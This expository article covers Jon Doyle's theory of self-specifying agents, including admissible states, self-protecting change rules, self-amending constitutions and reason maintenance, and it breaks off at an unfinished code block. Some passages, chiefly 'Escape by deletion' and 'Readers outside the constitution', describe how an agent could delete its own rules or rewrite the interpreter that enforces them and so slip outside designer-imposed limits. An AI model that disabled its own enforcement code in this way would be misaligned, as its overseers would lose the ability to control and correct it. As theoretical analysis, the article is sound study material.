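# Self-specification: how an AI agent could guide changes to its own mental structure

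## What does it mean for an agent to be its own programmer?

A self-specification is a statement inside an artificial agent about what the agent's own mental state should be like, which the agent acts on when it changes that state. The idea, which belongs to artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind, comes from the computer scientist Jon Doyle. In *The Foundations of Psychology* (1982), a technical report from Carnegie Mellon University, Doyle pointed out that a machine that revises its own beliefs, desires and skills needs, like any human programmer, a way to state what the result should be, so that it can change itself to fit. The passage appears almost word for word in the revised essay of 1991.

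### Programs, specifications and their readers

A program lists the steps a machine carries out, while a specification states what those steps should achieve and leaves the method open. For instance, a sorting program may compare neighbouring items and swap any that are out of order until none are. Its specification requires only that the output contain the same items as the input, in ascending order, so many different programs can meet it.

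Doyle noted that most programming languages gave programmers no formal way to state a program's purpose. Programmers could add comments in English, but the machine skipped them, so only the program text determined what happened. In response, computer scientists developed formal specification languages and verification, which means checking that the specification of a whole machine follows from the specifications of its parts and how those parts fit together. All of this served human readers. People find a pocket calculator interesting because they interpret its bit patterns as numbers, and a bank describes its accounting machine in terms of customers, deposits and balances rather than flip-flops.

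AI coding agents, as well as people, now read software specifications. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public code repositories, nearly all of them dating from 2025 or later. Developers or AI coding agents write these files, and the agents read them to plan and check the software they build. Because the agents can read ordinary language, the specifications no longer need to be formal. These files describe other software, whereas in Doyle's case the system that reads the specification is also the system it describes.

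### The agent as reader of its own specification

Doyle's doctoral thesis at MIT, *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (1980), argues that an agent in a changing world has to change either its surroundings or itself, and designs a reasoning program around that need. Much self-change is mundane, such as updating a belief about where a box is after moving it. Even then, Doyle wrote, the agent is "acting as the designer of its new state ...". No human is there to consult a specification and correct the result, so a specification can guide the change only if the agent reads it.

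A *component* is one element of the agent's mental state, such as a belief, a desire, an intention, a rule or a skill. The *state* is the set of components the agent has at one moment. Doyle (1983), in *Admissible State Semantics for Representational Systems*, writes D for the set of all components the agent could ever have, so every state S is a subset of D. A state *satisfies* a specification if it is as the specification requires. A *self-specification* is a component that places a requirement on the agent's own present or next state, and the *interpreter* is the process in the agent that reads its self-specifications and changes the state to satisfy them. Doyle (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, builds states from beliefs, desires and intentions but not skills, whereas the 1991 essay also counts procedures as components. The wider definition is more convenient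 here.

A delivery robot might believe that the van works, desire to deliver a parcel today, plan to drive to the address, and have the skill of planning routes. It could also have, as another component, the rule that *if the plan to drive is present, the belief that the van works must be present too*. This rule is a self-specification. It refers to the robot's plan and belief, not to the van itself. The robot's state satisfies the rule while both are present. If the belief is removed and nothing else changes, the state violates the rule and the interpreter has to change it. Dropping the plan or restoring the belief would each satisfy the rule, which doesn't specify which to do.

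This is a *state rule*, one that limits which components may occur together. A self-specification can also be a *change rule*, which limits what may follow the present state. An example is "Never drop a desire without adopting another in its place."

In a single day the robot might revise a component of every kind:

- **Belief.** The engine fails to start. The robot had predicted that it would, so it gives up the belief that the van works and adopts the belief that the van is broken.
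- **Plan.** The plan to drive now violates the rule. The robot drops it and plans to take a cargo bike.
- **Skill.** The route planner, a procedure for vans, sends the bike onto a motorway. The robot rewrites the procedure so that it takes the type of vehicle into account.
- **Desire.** By now the recipient's office has closed. The robot gives up the desire to deliver today and adopts a desire to deliver tomorrow morning.

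Doyle's 1980 thesis lists policies for cases much like these. An agent should try to explain the failure when an action's effects conflict with its prediction, and abandon an intention when the plan it belongs to has lost its justification. If a skill fails in a situation nobody had considered, the agent should extend its skills to cover it. If a desire promises only frustration for the foreseeable future, the agent should try to give it up. Doyle warned that the chapter offered hints for later research more than working techniques, and one of its examples shows a problem that remained. A program raises a crane, but the load stays on the ground. The program may have only imagined raising the crane, its sensors may be wrong, or the cable may have snapped. The policy calls for a revision but doesn't specify which one, either for this program or for the robot with the dead engine.

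### Describing oneself and specifying oneself

The robot's sentence "my plan to drive never occurs without the belief that the van works" can be a self-description or a self-specification. A self-description reports a fact about the robot, so if the robot turns out to have the plan without the belief, the sentence is false and should be corrected. A self-specification sets a standard for the robot, so the same mismatch is a reason to correct the robot.

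The second job is possible because an agent can change its own components. As Doyle put it in 1983, an agent that makes an inaccurate statement about those components can either retract the statement or make it true. It can't make a false statement about the van true by rewriting a belief, because that does not repair the engine. Doyle thought that much of what AI researchers called self-description was normative in this way, and therefore misnamed.

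Which job a sentence does depends on what the interpreter does when the sentence and the state disagree, not on how the sentence is worded. A note in memory that the agent never acts on works like a programmer's comment, even if it is phrased as a command. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of current systems, applies a similar test to memory: a stored record contributes to an agent's evolution only if it influences later updates and behaviour.

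An agent cannot make every statement about itself true by editing itself. A robot can make "I plan to take the bike" true by adopting that plan, but it cannot make "I plan good routes" true in the same way, because whether a route is good depends on the roads. Doyle concluded that an agent with only its current state to work with must interpret its self-specifications *narrowly*, as rules about its own parts.

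Doyle also used an older distinction between obeying a rule and following one. A falling stone obeys the law of gravitation without containing any statement of it. The robot counts as following its rule about driving because the rule is among its components, the interpreter reads it, and a different rule would have led to a different state.

### Self-programming and learning

Self-programming has proved hard to distinguish from learning, since learning systems also change their internal states. Goertzel, in *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features* (2011), began with the natural suggestion that learning changes the knowledge a program uses, while self-programming changes the program. But designers draw the line between program and knowledge in different places. Suppose system A has only a simple operating layer, onto which somebody has loaded ten thinking processes,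 while system B has ten closely matching processes built into its basic architecture. If both systems improve the same process in the same way, this definition counts B's change as self-programming and A's as learning.

Goertzel therefore made self-programming a matter of degree. For a feature x of a system over a period T,

self-programming(x; T) = amount of learning about(x; T) × intelligence-criticality(x; T),

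where a feature is intelligence-critical to the extent that changes in it help to predict changes in the system's intelligence. The robot's route planner would presumably score higher than its belief about one van. Both factors presuppose a measure of general intelligence, however, and the one Goertzel relied on is a formal definition with no practical test attached. Goertzel ended up ambivalent about whether the notion of self-programming matters much at all.

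*Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012) gives a stricter working definition, in which a self-programming system takes a goal and a set of actions and composes the actions into a program that it expects to reach the goal. The paper distinguishes three levels. A system at level one combines actions it already has, at level two it also creates new basic actions, and at level three it can change the principles by which it does either. Adjusting parameters inside an existing program does not count, because it composes nothing. Automatic programming, in which software turns a specification into code, does not count either, because the specification already contains everything the system will do.

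That last exclusion does not rule out Doyle's agent, even though the agent programs itself by consulting specifications. The robot's rule about driving is far from a complete blueprint, since it forbids only one combination of components, and the robot can add or remove such rules as it goes. A larger difference is that Doyle counts merely updating a belief as self-programming, which Thórisson and colleagues would not.

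Recent work has not clarified the border between ordinary learning and self-improvement. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) contrast ordinary machine learning, which tunes parameters within a fixed architecture, with true self-improvement, in which a system rewrites its own operating logic. But their formal definition of self-improvement includes changes to a model's parameters if the system itself causes them. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) goes further and treats an agent's changes to its own learning algorithm as a problem within standard online and continual learning.

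Doyle asks whether a statement of the intended state guides the change. Changes in either category may or may not be guided this way, so the border between the categories probably matters less to his problem than it seems to. A system can learn a great deal by adjusting numbers without containing any rule about what those numbers should be. The robot that drops its driving plan has learned very little, but it has consulted a specification of itself.

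### Thinking as self-interpretation

The 1991 essay closes with a much bolder proposal, Doyle's "thesis of self-interpretation", which holds that to think is to write narrow specifications of oneself and interpret them. On this view, every mental action adds, removes or reinterprets self-specifications. Doyle offered the thesis partly as advice to builders, who could describe an agent's psychology as a set of statements about its own parts and have an interpreter keep the agent's state consistent with them. Constraint-based programming systems already worked this way, although they could handle only the simplest specifications. The thesis may be useful advice even if it is false, but accepting it as a claim about all thinking requires evidence, and Doyle's own writings give two reasons to doubt it.

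One objection is that the thesis may be too easy to satisfy. Doyle defines a possible mind so broadly that a soda machine qualifies, given an accurate description of its insides. If any process counts as satisfying a specification of itself, nothing could refute the thesis. The distinction between obeying and following a rule helps, because the thesis can be tested if it requires the rules to be actual components that the interpreter reads. The test is to change one rule, leave everything else alone, and see whether the agent's thinking changes accordingly.

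On that stricter reading, much thinking seems not to count as self-specification. The program in the 1980 thesis was to take most of its steps through primitive procedures that ran without inspection, and Doyle called its explicit plans and desires the "tip of the iceberg". In 1988, Doyle even ranked the power of purely habitual behaviour, governed by fixed and rigid rules, among the major discoveries of artificial intelligence. A defender can reply that the program in the 1980 design compiles its unconscious skills out of plans it once followed deliberately. But this reply supports only the weaker and more plausible thesis that self-specification explains where a skill came from and how the agent repairs it, but not each step of its use.

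Even the weaker thesis needs an account of what guides an agent's changes to itself. The robot's rule prohibited planning to drive without believing that it had a working van, but did not settle whether to change the plan or the belief. The robot could also have deleted the rule. Something has to select among these changes, and if that is a further set of rules, the robot can revise those too.

It also needs an account of what gives a rule its content. The rule about driving is a pattern in memory, and it concerns driving only because the interpreter treats it that way. An agent that can rewrite its skills may also be able to rewrite its interpreter. The same pattern could then require a different state.

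## How can a mental state contain rules about what it may contain?

The robot's rule about driving is part of the robot's state and also limits what that state may contain. By 1983 several AI researchers had proposed defining a component's meaning by translating it into sentences of logic. Translating a rule about the agent's own components requires one language for the components and a second for talking about the first. Doyle thought such translations were sound in theory but too convoluted for designers to follow, so the 1983 paper instead defines a component's meaning as the set of states in which it may occur. This approach is called *admissible state semantics*.

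### What a component allows

Every state S is, as before, a subset of D, the set of all possible components. Write P(D) for the set of all subsets of D. An interpretation function I assigns to each component d a set of states, I(d), and d may occur only in those. Doyle's simplest cases are:

- **Indifferent.** I(d) = P(D), so d may occur in any state. A belief purely about the weather is like this.
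- **Requires.** I(d) = {S ⊆ D : A ⊆ S}, so d may occur only together with every component in the set A.
- **Forbids.** I(d) = {S ⊆ D : S ∩ A = ∅}, so d may occur only where no component in A does.

A state is *admissible* if it is among the states that each of its own components allows:

Q = {S ⊆ D : S ∈ I(d) for every d in S}.

A component outside S places no limit on S. If I(d) is empty, d can never occur. *A Society of Mind* (Doyle, 1983) uses this to exclude senseless components. The designer can define I using any convenient mathematics, and the components don't have to be sentences.

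Inheritance links are a less trivial case. Once a programmer had described bicycles, a link named IS-A let the description of cargo bikes copy from that of bicycles. It is tempting to read the link as an implication, that every cargo bike is a bicycle. Doyle pointed out that many such links meant no more than "ditto". A programmer might describe tigers by linking them to lions and listing the differences, without believing that any tiger is a lion. For a description x with IS-A links, the simplest interpretation is

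I(x) = {S ⊆ D : p(x) = p(y) for every y in IS-A(x) and every property p of y other than IS-A}.

Since y has to match its own ancestors in the same way, properties pass down the whole chain in any admissible state. But this version allows no exceptions. If the description of bicycles gives them two wheels, no admissible state can contain a three-wheeled cargo bike linked to that description. Doyle offered this version only as an illustration, and sketched a fuller treatment for a language called SRL, in which each link specifies which properties it passes on and under what conditions.

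The other example comes from Marvin Minsky's theory of memory, in which a mind consists of many simple "mental agents" and a state of mind is the set of those that are active. A K-line is a mental agent that switches on a set A of others. Doyle's formula for it is I(K) = {S ⊆ D : A ⊆ S}, the same as for "requires", although nothing in a K-line resembles a sentence. A K-line causes the others to become active, but the formula only excludes states in which the K-line is active and some member of A isn't, so switching the K-line off would also satisfy it.

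### Seven admissible states out of eight

The robot's rule has the same gap. Suppose D has only three members: a, the plan to drive; b, the belief that the van works; and r, the rule that a requires b. The plan and the belief are indifferent, so I(a) = I(b) = P(D). For the rule,

I(r) = {S ⊆ D : if a ∈ S, then b ∈ S}.

Three components make eight possible states.

| State | Admissible? | Reason |
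|---|---|---|
| ∅ | yes | no component is present to exclude it |
| {a} | yes | the rule is absent |
| {b} | yes | the rule is absent |
| {a, b} | yes | the rule is absent |
| {r} | yes | there is no plan to drive |
| {b, r} | yes | there is no plan to drive |
| {a, b, r} | yes | the plan and the belief are both present |
| {a, r} | no | the plan is present without the belief |

Adding a component can make an admissible state inadmissible, or the reverse. For example, {a} is admissible, {a, r} is not, and {a, b, r} is. The interpreter therefore has to test whole states and can't approve components one at a time.

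### Escape by deletion

Suppose the van breaks down while the robot is in {a, b, r}. The robot has to give up b, which leaves {a, r}, the one inadmissible state. The designer presumably wants the robot to drop its plan and move to {r}. But {a} is also admissible, and in that state the robot still plans to drive a van it no longer believes works, having deleted the rule against doing so. The definition of Q allows this because, as Doyle wrote in 1988, it treats a state as "not being bound to observe laws it does not adopt".

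A preference for small changes doesn't protect the rule either. One measure in the 1988 report counts the components that differ between two states, and {r} and {a} each differ from {a, b, r} by two, so they tie. If the robot breaks the tie by how much it wants to drive, it will choose {a}. Doyle considered such measures unsatisfactory outside simple cases because they treat a well-established truth and a rumour as equally good to discard.

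The extreme case is the empty state ∅, which is admissible for every choice of D and I because it contains nothing that could exclude it. An agent can therefore always satisfy its self-specifications by having none. Doyle compared states that satisfy their own rules to the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and attitudes agree. The comparison fits {a, b, r} well enough, but {a} and ∅ are free of disagreement only because they contain no principles.

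A designer could try to close the gap by attaching the requirement to the plan itself, with I(a) = {S ⊆ D : b ∈ S}. Then {a} is inadmissible whether or not r exists, and the robot has no separate rule to delete. This works only if D contains no other plan with the same effect. If D contains a second driving plan, a′, with I(a′) = P(D), the robot can replace a with a′ and drive off without b in its state.

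### Restrictions that no component represents

Doyle's own remedy was to let the designer restrict the states further, without any component that represents the restriction. Let R be the set of states the designer permits. A *legal* state must be both admissible and in R. If R excludes only the empty state, {a} remains legal and the robot can still escape. If R contains exactly the states that include r, the only legal states are {r}, {b, r} and {a, b, r}. When the van breaks down, the only legal state without b is {r}, so the robot has to drop its plan.

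Doyle called the restrictions in I local and any others global. A designer can convert nearly every global restriction into local ones. If L is the set of legal states, let I′(d) = L for every component d. A nonempty state then satisfies its components exactly when it belongs to L, so the admissible states are L ∪ {∅}. In the robot's case, even the plan to drive now requires r, so the robot can discard the rule only by discarding everything else too. The empty state is therefore always admissible for an agent whose components represent all the restrictions on it, which limits the ambition, current when Doyle wrote, of building completely "self-descriptive" systems.

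The 1988 report rebuilds the same idea as a *satisfaction system*, which consists of a logic for the agent's components and a meaning function like I. The logic, which Doyle took from the computer scientist Dana Scott, determines which sets of components are consistent and which components follow from which. A state is legal if it is consistent, contains everything that follows from its members, and satisfies every self-specification it contains. It isn't enough for some other state to satisfy those self-specifications. For example, {a, b, r} satisfies the self-specifications in {a, r}, but {a, r} does not, so {a, r} is not legal.

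In this version the designer can exclude the empty state by making some component follow from no premises, so that it appears in every state. Doyle noted that these permanent components need not be logical truths. If the designer chooses r, the states are again {r}, {b, r} and {a, b, r}.

The drawback is that the robot can never remove r, however good its reasons. If it later starts to prepare routes for vans that are still in the repair shop, the rule would block a sensible plan, and the robot would have to wait for its designer to remove it. A protection the agent adopts for itself would be more flexible, but it can't be another state rule, since the agent could delete that one too.

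### Rules about the next state

In 1988, Doyle used the term *constitutive intention* for a self-specification that the agent always and immediately follows. Such an intention concerns only the agent's own structure, and the agent can carry it out directly and keeps it in force until abandoning it. The agent starts with some of these intentions and adopts others later, and Doyle allowed the later ones to amend the originals. Constitutive intentions include both state rules, which apply to the state that contains them, and change rules, which apply to the step out of that state.

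For a change rule c, let J(c) be the set of steps it allows, each written as a pair (S, S′) of a state and its successor. The step from the state at time t to the state at time t + 1 is legal only if

(Sₜ, Sₜ₊₁) ∈ J(c) for every change rule c in Sₜ.

The new state must also be legal in the earlier sense. The old state, Sₜ, supplies the change rules, so an agent that deletes a change rule must still satisfy it in the step that deletes it. State rules stop applying as soon as the agent deletes them.

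This makes a large difference to the rule "keep this rule". As a state rule it would be I(k) = {S ⊆ D : k ∈ S}, which is useless, because every state that contains k contains k. As a change rule it is

J(k) = {(S, S′) : k ∈ S′}.

Suppose k is in the agent's initial state, S₀. If k is in Sₜ and the next step is legal, then the step belongs to J(k), so k is in Sₜ₊₁ too. By induction, k is in every state the agent can reach by legal steps, though the agent can change anything else about itself.

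To protect r, the rule about driving, the robot can adopt a change rule k that requires the next state to contain both r and k. When the van breaks down, {a, b, r, k} can then lead only to {r, k}. The rule k mentions itself because, if it required only r, the robot could delete k in one step, keeping r, and delete r in the next. Two rules can also protect each other without self-reference. If k₁ requires the next state to contain k₂, and k₂ requires it to contain k₁, the same induction shows that both survive.

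The proof assumes that the interpreter takes only legal steps. Doyle noted that some changes of attitude merely happen to an agent, through outside or bodily influences. A memory fault or a programmer's edit can remove k without any check of J(k).

### When no next state is legal

Change rules can also conflict. Suppose one requires the next state to contain b, and another requires it not to. The state that holds both rules may still be admissible, because they conflict only over its successor. But no successor is legal, and the agent can't comply by staying as it is, since repeating the present state is also a step.

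Sensible rules can have this effect in combination. Suppose the robot has the state rule r and three change rules: keep r, keep the plan to drive until the parcel arrives, and drop any belief that an observation contradicts. These usually cause no trouble, but when the engine fails to start, the next state has to contain a and r but not b, and every such state violates r. The interpreter can't find this problem by comparing only the change rules, because they don't directly contradict one another.

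Doyle regarded conflicts between intentions as more common and less serious than conflicts between beliefs, because they often arise only because the agent lacks priorities. Two intentions that are incompatible now may be compatible if the agent carries out one of them later. The agent can therefore use a priority to postpone a change rule to a later state. But many change rules are conditional, and a postponed rule's condition may no longer hold when its turn comes, in which case postponing the rule amounts to abandoning it. If priorities don't settle the conflict, the agent can satisfy the compatible subset of rules that it most prefers. Doyle suggested using only a few simple preferences, so that the agent can check that they are consistent. Production systems, which are programs made of condition-and-action rules, already chose among applicable rules in a similar way, by position in a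 list, by how specific each rule was, or by how recently its condition had become true.

Either repair undermines the proof that k survives, because the induction requires the interpreter to enforce every change rule at every step. An interpreter that may set some rules aside could set aside k. The permanence of "keep this rule" then depends on its priority, and if the agent can also edit its priorities, it needs another rule to preserve them.

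### Constitutions that amend themselves

*Mental Constitutions and Limited Rationality* (Doyle, 1989) calls the restrictions on an agent's permissible states its *constitution*. Some of these restrictions are fixed, chiefly the logic that every state must respect, and the rest are laws that the agent may adopt or abandon. For the designer, a constitution resembles the integrity constraints that limit what a database may contain, while for the agent it is something to amend. A constitution can be worth having even though it restricts choice, because working out long-term consequences afresh at every decision takes a lot of effort, and a rule that excludes tempting but harmful options may serve the agent better. Doyle's example was Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens and survive.

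Lawyers have argued for decades about whether a constitution can amend the clause that governs its own amendment. Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, raised the problem about article 88 of Denmark's constitution. Ratti (2019), in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. The constitution may be amended by procedure Q, and only by Q.
2. By procedure Q, the legislature has enacted a clause stating that the constitution may be amended by procedure R, and only by R.
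3. Therefore the constitution may be amended by R, and only by R.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, so Ross held that the old clause could not make the new one valid. Ross also thought that a clause that refers to itself is meaningless. According to Ratti, almost everyone now rejects that view.

One common reply appeals to time. The legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin held that the two clauses belong to different "momentary constitutions", one in force before the amendment and one after. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) likewise argues that self-reference in legal change stands for a time dimension that basic first-order logic can't represent.

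Doyle's change rules include that dimension. Let q be the rule that the agent may alter its change rules only by procedure Q, and q′ the same rule with R in place of Q. By following Q, the agent can delete q and add q′ in one legal step. Afterwards, it is still true that the old state contained q, and this does not contradict the fact that the new state contains q′.

Ratti objects that Bulygin's reply assumes the new clause replaces the old one, which happens only if the new clause repeals the old one or the legal system has a general principle that later law prevails. Similarly, if the agent adds q′ but forgets to delete q, its next state contains both. No procedure can satisfy both, so the agent has accidentally made its change rules unchangeable.

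Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, rejects the appeal to time for a different reason. Separating the clauses in time prevents them from being in force together, but the conclusion of Ross's inference still contradicts a premise, and nobody may withdraw a premise halfway through a deduction. This is a good objection if legal change is a kind of deduction, but Suber doesn't think it is. Doyle's steps aren't deductions either, so the objection doesn't affect them. Forty-seven of the fifty American states have used an amending clause to amend itself, and Suber argues that such an amendment is lawful because citizens and officials accept it, whether or not it is contradictory.

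Ross's own solution was to add a higher rule that nobody can change. *A Fossilised Constitution?* (da Silva, 2004) describes this rule as an instruction to obey the authority that article 88 sets up until it names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on indefinitely. The philosopher Norbert Hoerster replied that the content of this rule was arbitrary. The original rule would also be irrelevant after a hundred changes of authority, when all that would matter is whether people accept the current clause.

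Doyle's agent does have a rule like the one Ross wanted. Every step must satisfy whatever change rules are in the present state. That requirement is part of how the interpreter works, not a component of the state. Hoerster's objections have little force here, and Ross's theory fits a machine better than it fits Danish law, because a programmer can find the rule by reading the interpreter's code, and the hundredth step depends on that code as much as the first did.

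### Readers outside the constitution

The analogy is weaker for entrenchment, which means making a rule hard or impossible to change. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. *Continuing* omnipotence is the power to do anything at any time except permanently limit that power. *Self-embracing* omnipotence also includes the power to limit itself permanently. An agent that can adopt k has self-embracing power over its own state. To leave it with continuing power, a designer has to exclude from D both k and combinations like k₁ and k₂, which have the same effect without looking permanent.

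Suber argues that irrevocable self-limitation fails in law. A clause that declares itself unchangeable depends, like every other clause, on people accepting it. A later generation may decide that no generation can bind the next and change the clause, and courts typically approve the change. Suber concludes that law can tolerate paradox but not immutability. Nearly the reverse is true of Doyle's agent. Its interpreter can enforce k forever, because enforcement doesn't depend on acceptance. But no step can satisfy two contradictory change rules, so an interpreter without priorities stops or breaks a rule, whereas a court can still reach a judgment.

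Outside interpreters can also find unwritten limits in a constitution. Brazil's constitution forbids amendments aimed at abolishing federalism, free elections, the separation of powers or individual rights, but it doesn't expressly protect the clause that contains this prohibition. The jurist Ferreira Filho inferred that a "double amendment" would be lawful, in which the first amendment repeals the prohibition and the second abolishes what it protected. The robot used the same method to escape the change rule that protected r but not the rule itself. Da Silva answers that a legislature gets its amending power from a higher authority and can't alter the limits set by that authority, even where the text doesn't mention them. On this view, the express protection that some German state constitutions give their amendment procedures is redundant.

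A court can adopt da Silva's argument, but Doyle's interpreter has only the rules in the present state and whatever restrictions the designer built in. The self-protecting part of k is therefore essential for the robot. A designer who wants a limit that the state's own rules don't contain has to put it in R.

Designers and operators outside the agent can still stop it and edit its state, much as citizens can replace a constitution. Outside enforcement also saved Ulysses. The ropes weren't among his intentions, so he couldn't untie them by changing his mind. The robot's interpreter serves the same purpose as the ropes, but only if the robot can't rewrite it. A robot that can rewrite its interpreter can leave k untouched in its state and remove the code that enforces k.

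## How do an agent's own rules guide changes in its beliefs?

The robot's rule about driving doesn't determine what to change when the van breaks down. *Reason maintenance* narrows that choice by having the agent record why it holds each component and, after every change, keep only the components that the records still support. Doyle thought it perhaps the clearest example of self-specification in artificial intelligence.

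*A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) presented a program for the method. The program works inside a larger reasoning system, which makes inferences and plans and passes the program a record of how it reached them. Because the program never checks whether anything is true, *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance* (Doyle, 1983) switched to the "less deceptive" name reason maintenance system (RMS).

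### What a reason requires

A *reason* is a state rule (A, B, c), where A and B are sets of components and c is a single component. If the state contains everything in A and nothing in B, it must also contain c. In the notation of admissible states,

I((A, B, c)) = {S ⊆ D : if A ⊆ S and S ∩ B = ∅, then c ∈ S}.

A state satisfies a reason if it contains c, or if it fails the reason's condition by lacking something in A or containing something in B.

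If A and B are both empty, the reason makes c a *premise*, which the agent holds unconditionally. If only B is empty, the reason works like an ordinary step of inference. If B is not empty, the reason makes c an *assumption*, which the agent may have to give up when it learns more.

As before, let a be the plan to drive and b the belief that the van works. Let f be the belief that the van is broken, and l the belief that a warning light is on. The robot has three reasons:

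- (∅, {f}, b): unless it believes that the van is broken, it believes that the van works.
- ({b}, ∅, a): if it believes that the van works, it plans to drive.
- ({l}, ∅, f): if it believes that the warning light is on, it believes that the van is broken.

The first reason lets the robot assume that a van works without inspecting it. In 1988, Doyle defended assumptions like this by the effort they save. Suppose that loading the van and trying to start it takes effort T, a full inspection takes M, and the van works with probability p. If the robot assumes that the van works, it uses T, plus M if the van is broken, for an average of T + (1 − p)M. This is less than the effort of inspecting first whenever pM > T. If trying the van takes five minutes, inspecting it takes an hour and p is 0.9, the robot needs 11 minutes on average instead of 60.

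### Beliefs without support

Suppose the robot has no belief that the warning light is on. Seven of the sixteen possible combinations of the components a, b, f and l satisfy all three reasons: {a, b}, {f}, {a, f}, {a, b, f}, {f, l}, {a, f, l} and {a, b, f, l}. The designer intended only {a, b}.

In {f}, for example, the robot believes that the van is broken although no light is on. This state violates none of the reasons, because the presence of f makes the first reason's condition fail, the absence of b makes the second's fail, and the absence of l makes the third's fail. But the robot's only reason for f requires l, so nothing supports the belief. Choosing the smallest state that satisfies the reasons doesn't rule out {f} either, because removing f leaves the empty state, which violates the first reason.

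Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, therefore requires a state to be *grounded*. A grounded state satisfies all the agent's reasons, and its components can form a list in which each component c has a reason (A, B, c) such that

- every member of A comes earlier in the list, and
- no member of B is anywhere in the state.

The state {a, b} passes. The belief b can come first because its reason requires only that f be absent. Then a can follow because b is already in the list. The other six states fail because each contains f or l, and l has no reason.

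The list also rules out circular support. Suppose the robot's only reason to believe that the depot is open is its belief that the staff are there, and its only reason to believe that the staff are there is its belief that the depot is open. A state with both beliefs satisfies both reasons, but each belief would have to come after the other in the list, so the robot's grounded state contains neither.

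Groundedness also rules out the robot's earlier solution of deleting its rule about driving and keeping the plan. The reason ({b}, ∅, a) doesn't itself forbid planning to drive without believing that the van works. But a has no other support, so it becomes unsupported if the robot either gives up b or deletes the reason. To keep the plan, the robot has to add a new reason for it, such as the premise (∅, ∅, a). It can still delete every reason it has, which leads back to the empty state.

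The list contains the beliefs and plans but not the reasons, which need no support in this version. Doyle noted that a designer can also treat reasons as components that other reasons support. The agent can then make every change to its beliefs by adding reasons, because a new reason can defeat an old one.

### Relabelling after a change

RMS labels each component *in* if the present state contains it and *out* if not, and stores what each label depends on. When the larger system adds or removes a reason, RMS has to find a new grounded state. In simplified form, the 1979 algorithm does this in five steps:

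1. Check whether the change affects any label. A new reason for a component that is already in does not, and neither does a new reason whose condition fails.
2. If it does, erase the label of that component and of every component whose label depended on it, directly or through others.
3. Label a component in if one of its reasons has everything in A labelled in and everything in B labelled out. Label it out if all its reasons fail or it has none. Repeat until no more labels follow.
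4. If some components are still unlabelled, their reasons run in circles. Guess that one of them is out and go back to step 3, revising the guess if it doesn't work.
5. If a component that stands for a contradiction is now in, look for an assumption to give up.

Step 3 relies only on components that already have labels, so it can't create circular support. In the depot example, it leaves both beliefs unlabeled, and step 4 then labels them "out".

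If the robot is in {a, b} and sees the warning light come on, the larger system adds the premise (∅, ∅, l). Since f depends on l, b on f, and a on b, RMS erases all four labels. It then labels l in because l is now a premise, and f in because l is in. It labels b out because b's only reason requires f to be out, and a out because b is out. The new state is {f, l}.

If the light goes off again, the larger system removes the premise. Now l has no reason, so l and f go out, and b and a come back in. The robot doesn't have to plan again, because the reason for its plan stayed in memory while the plan was out. This saves work, but an old plan can also return after circumstances have changed in ways its reasons don't cover.

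### Too few grounded states, or too many

Some sets of reasons have no grounded state. The simplest example is the single reason (∅, {d}, d), which requires d to be present if it is absent. A state without d violates this reason, while a state with d satisfies it but leaves d unsupported, because the reason supports d only when d is absent.

Two sensible rules can have the same effect. Suppose the robot belongs to a fleet whose members all plan in the same way, and it has these reasons:

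- (∅, {jam}, main road): take the main road unless it will be jammed.
- ({main road}, ∅, jam): if the plan is to take the main road, expect a jam there.

If the robot doesn't expect a jam, it has to plan to take the main road and therefore has to expect a jam. If it does expect one, it drops the plan, which was its only support for expecting a jam. The state {jam} is admissible, but no state is grounded. The 1979 program could fail outright in such cases, though Doyle said some of its successors had corrected this flaw.

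Other sets of reasons have more than one grounded state. If the robot plans to take the van unless it plans to take the bike, and to take the bike unless it plans to take the van, then {van} and {bike} are both grounded. Doyle proved that when the same reasons have two grounded states, neither state contains the other, and the condition of at least one reason holds in one state and fails in the other, as the conditions of both reasons do here.

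RMS tries to pick the grounded state closest to the present one, so a robot that already plans to take the van will keep that plan. The state therefore depends on the agent's history as well as its reasons, and two robots with identical reasons can have different plans without either being mistaken.

### Reasons as logic programs

Gelfond and Lifschitz arrived at essentially the same definition from a different problem in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988). In a logic programming language such as Prolog, a program is a set of rules, and "not x" holds if the program gives no grounds for x. They wanted to define which conclusions follow from a program with such conditions. A reason (A, B, c) corresponds to the rule "c if everything in A holds and nothing in B does".

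To check whether a candidate set of conclusions M is a *stable model*, we delete every rule that requires the absence of something in M, then delete the absence conditions from the remaining rules. The resulting rules contain no "not", so they have one smallest set of conclusions. M is a stable model if that set is exactly M.

With M = {a, b}, the first of the robot's three reasons stays as the rule "b", because f isn't in M. The others are "a if b" and "f if l". Together, the three rules give {a, b}, so this set is stable. With M = {f}, the first rule disappears and the other two give the empty set rather than {f}, so {f} is not stable.

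Gelfond and Lifschitz also gave a one-rule program with no stable model, which matches the case of d, and a two-rule program with two stable models, which matches the case of the van and the bike. They showed that a program has exactly one stable model if it is *stratified*, which means that no chain of rules leads from a conclusion back to itself through a "not". The robot's original reasons are stratified, but the reasons about the main road and those about the van and the bike are not.

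Checking whether a state is grounded is fairly fast. Doyle showed that the time grows at most with the cube of the number of possible components, but he didn't know whether a program could also find a grounded state quickly. In 1990, Charles Elkan proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on some sets of reasons. The difficulty comes from the absence conditions, since updating the state also takes at most cubic time if every B is empty.

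Stable models, also called "answer sets", became the basis of *answer set programming*. In *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming*, Lifschitz recalls that several researchers developed the idea independently, among them the philosopher Kit Fine, who called them "felicitous models". Gelfond and Lifschitz had excluded programs with several stable models from their definition, but answer set programmers write such programs on purpose, so that each answer set is one solution to a problem, such as one workable timetable.

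Current solvers include clingo, from the University of Potsdam, and DLV, which researchers in Vienna and Calabria developed. In clingo, the robot's reasons are three lines:

```
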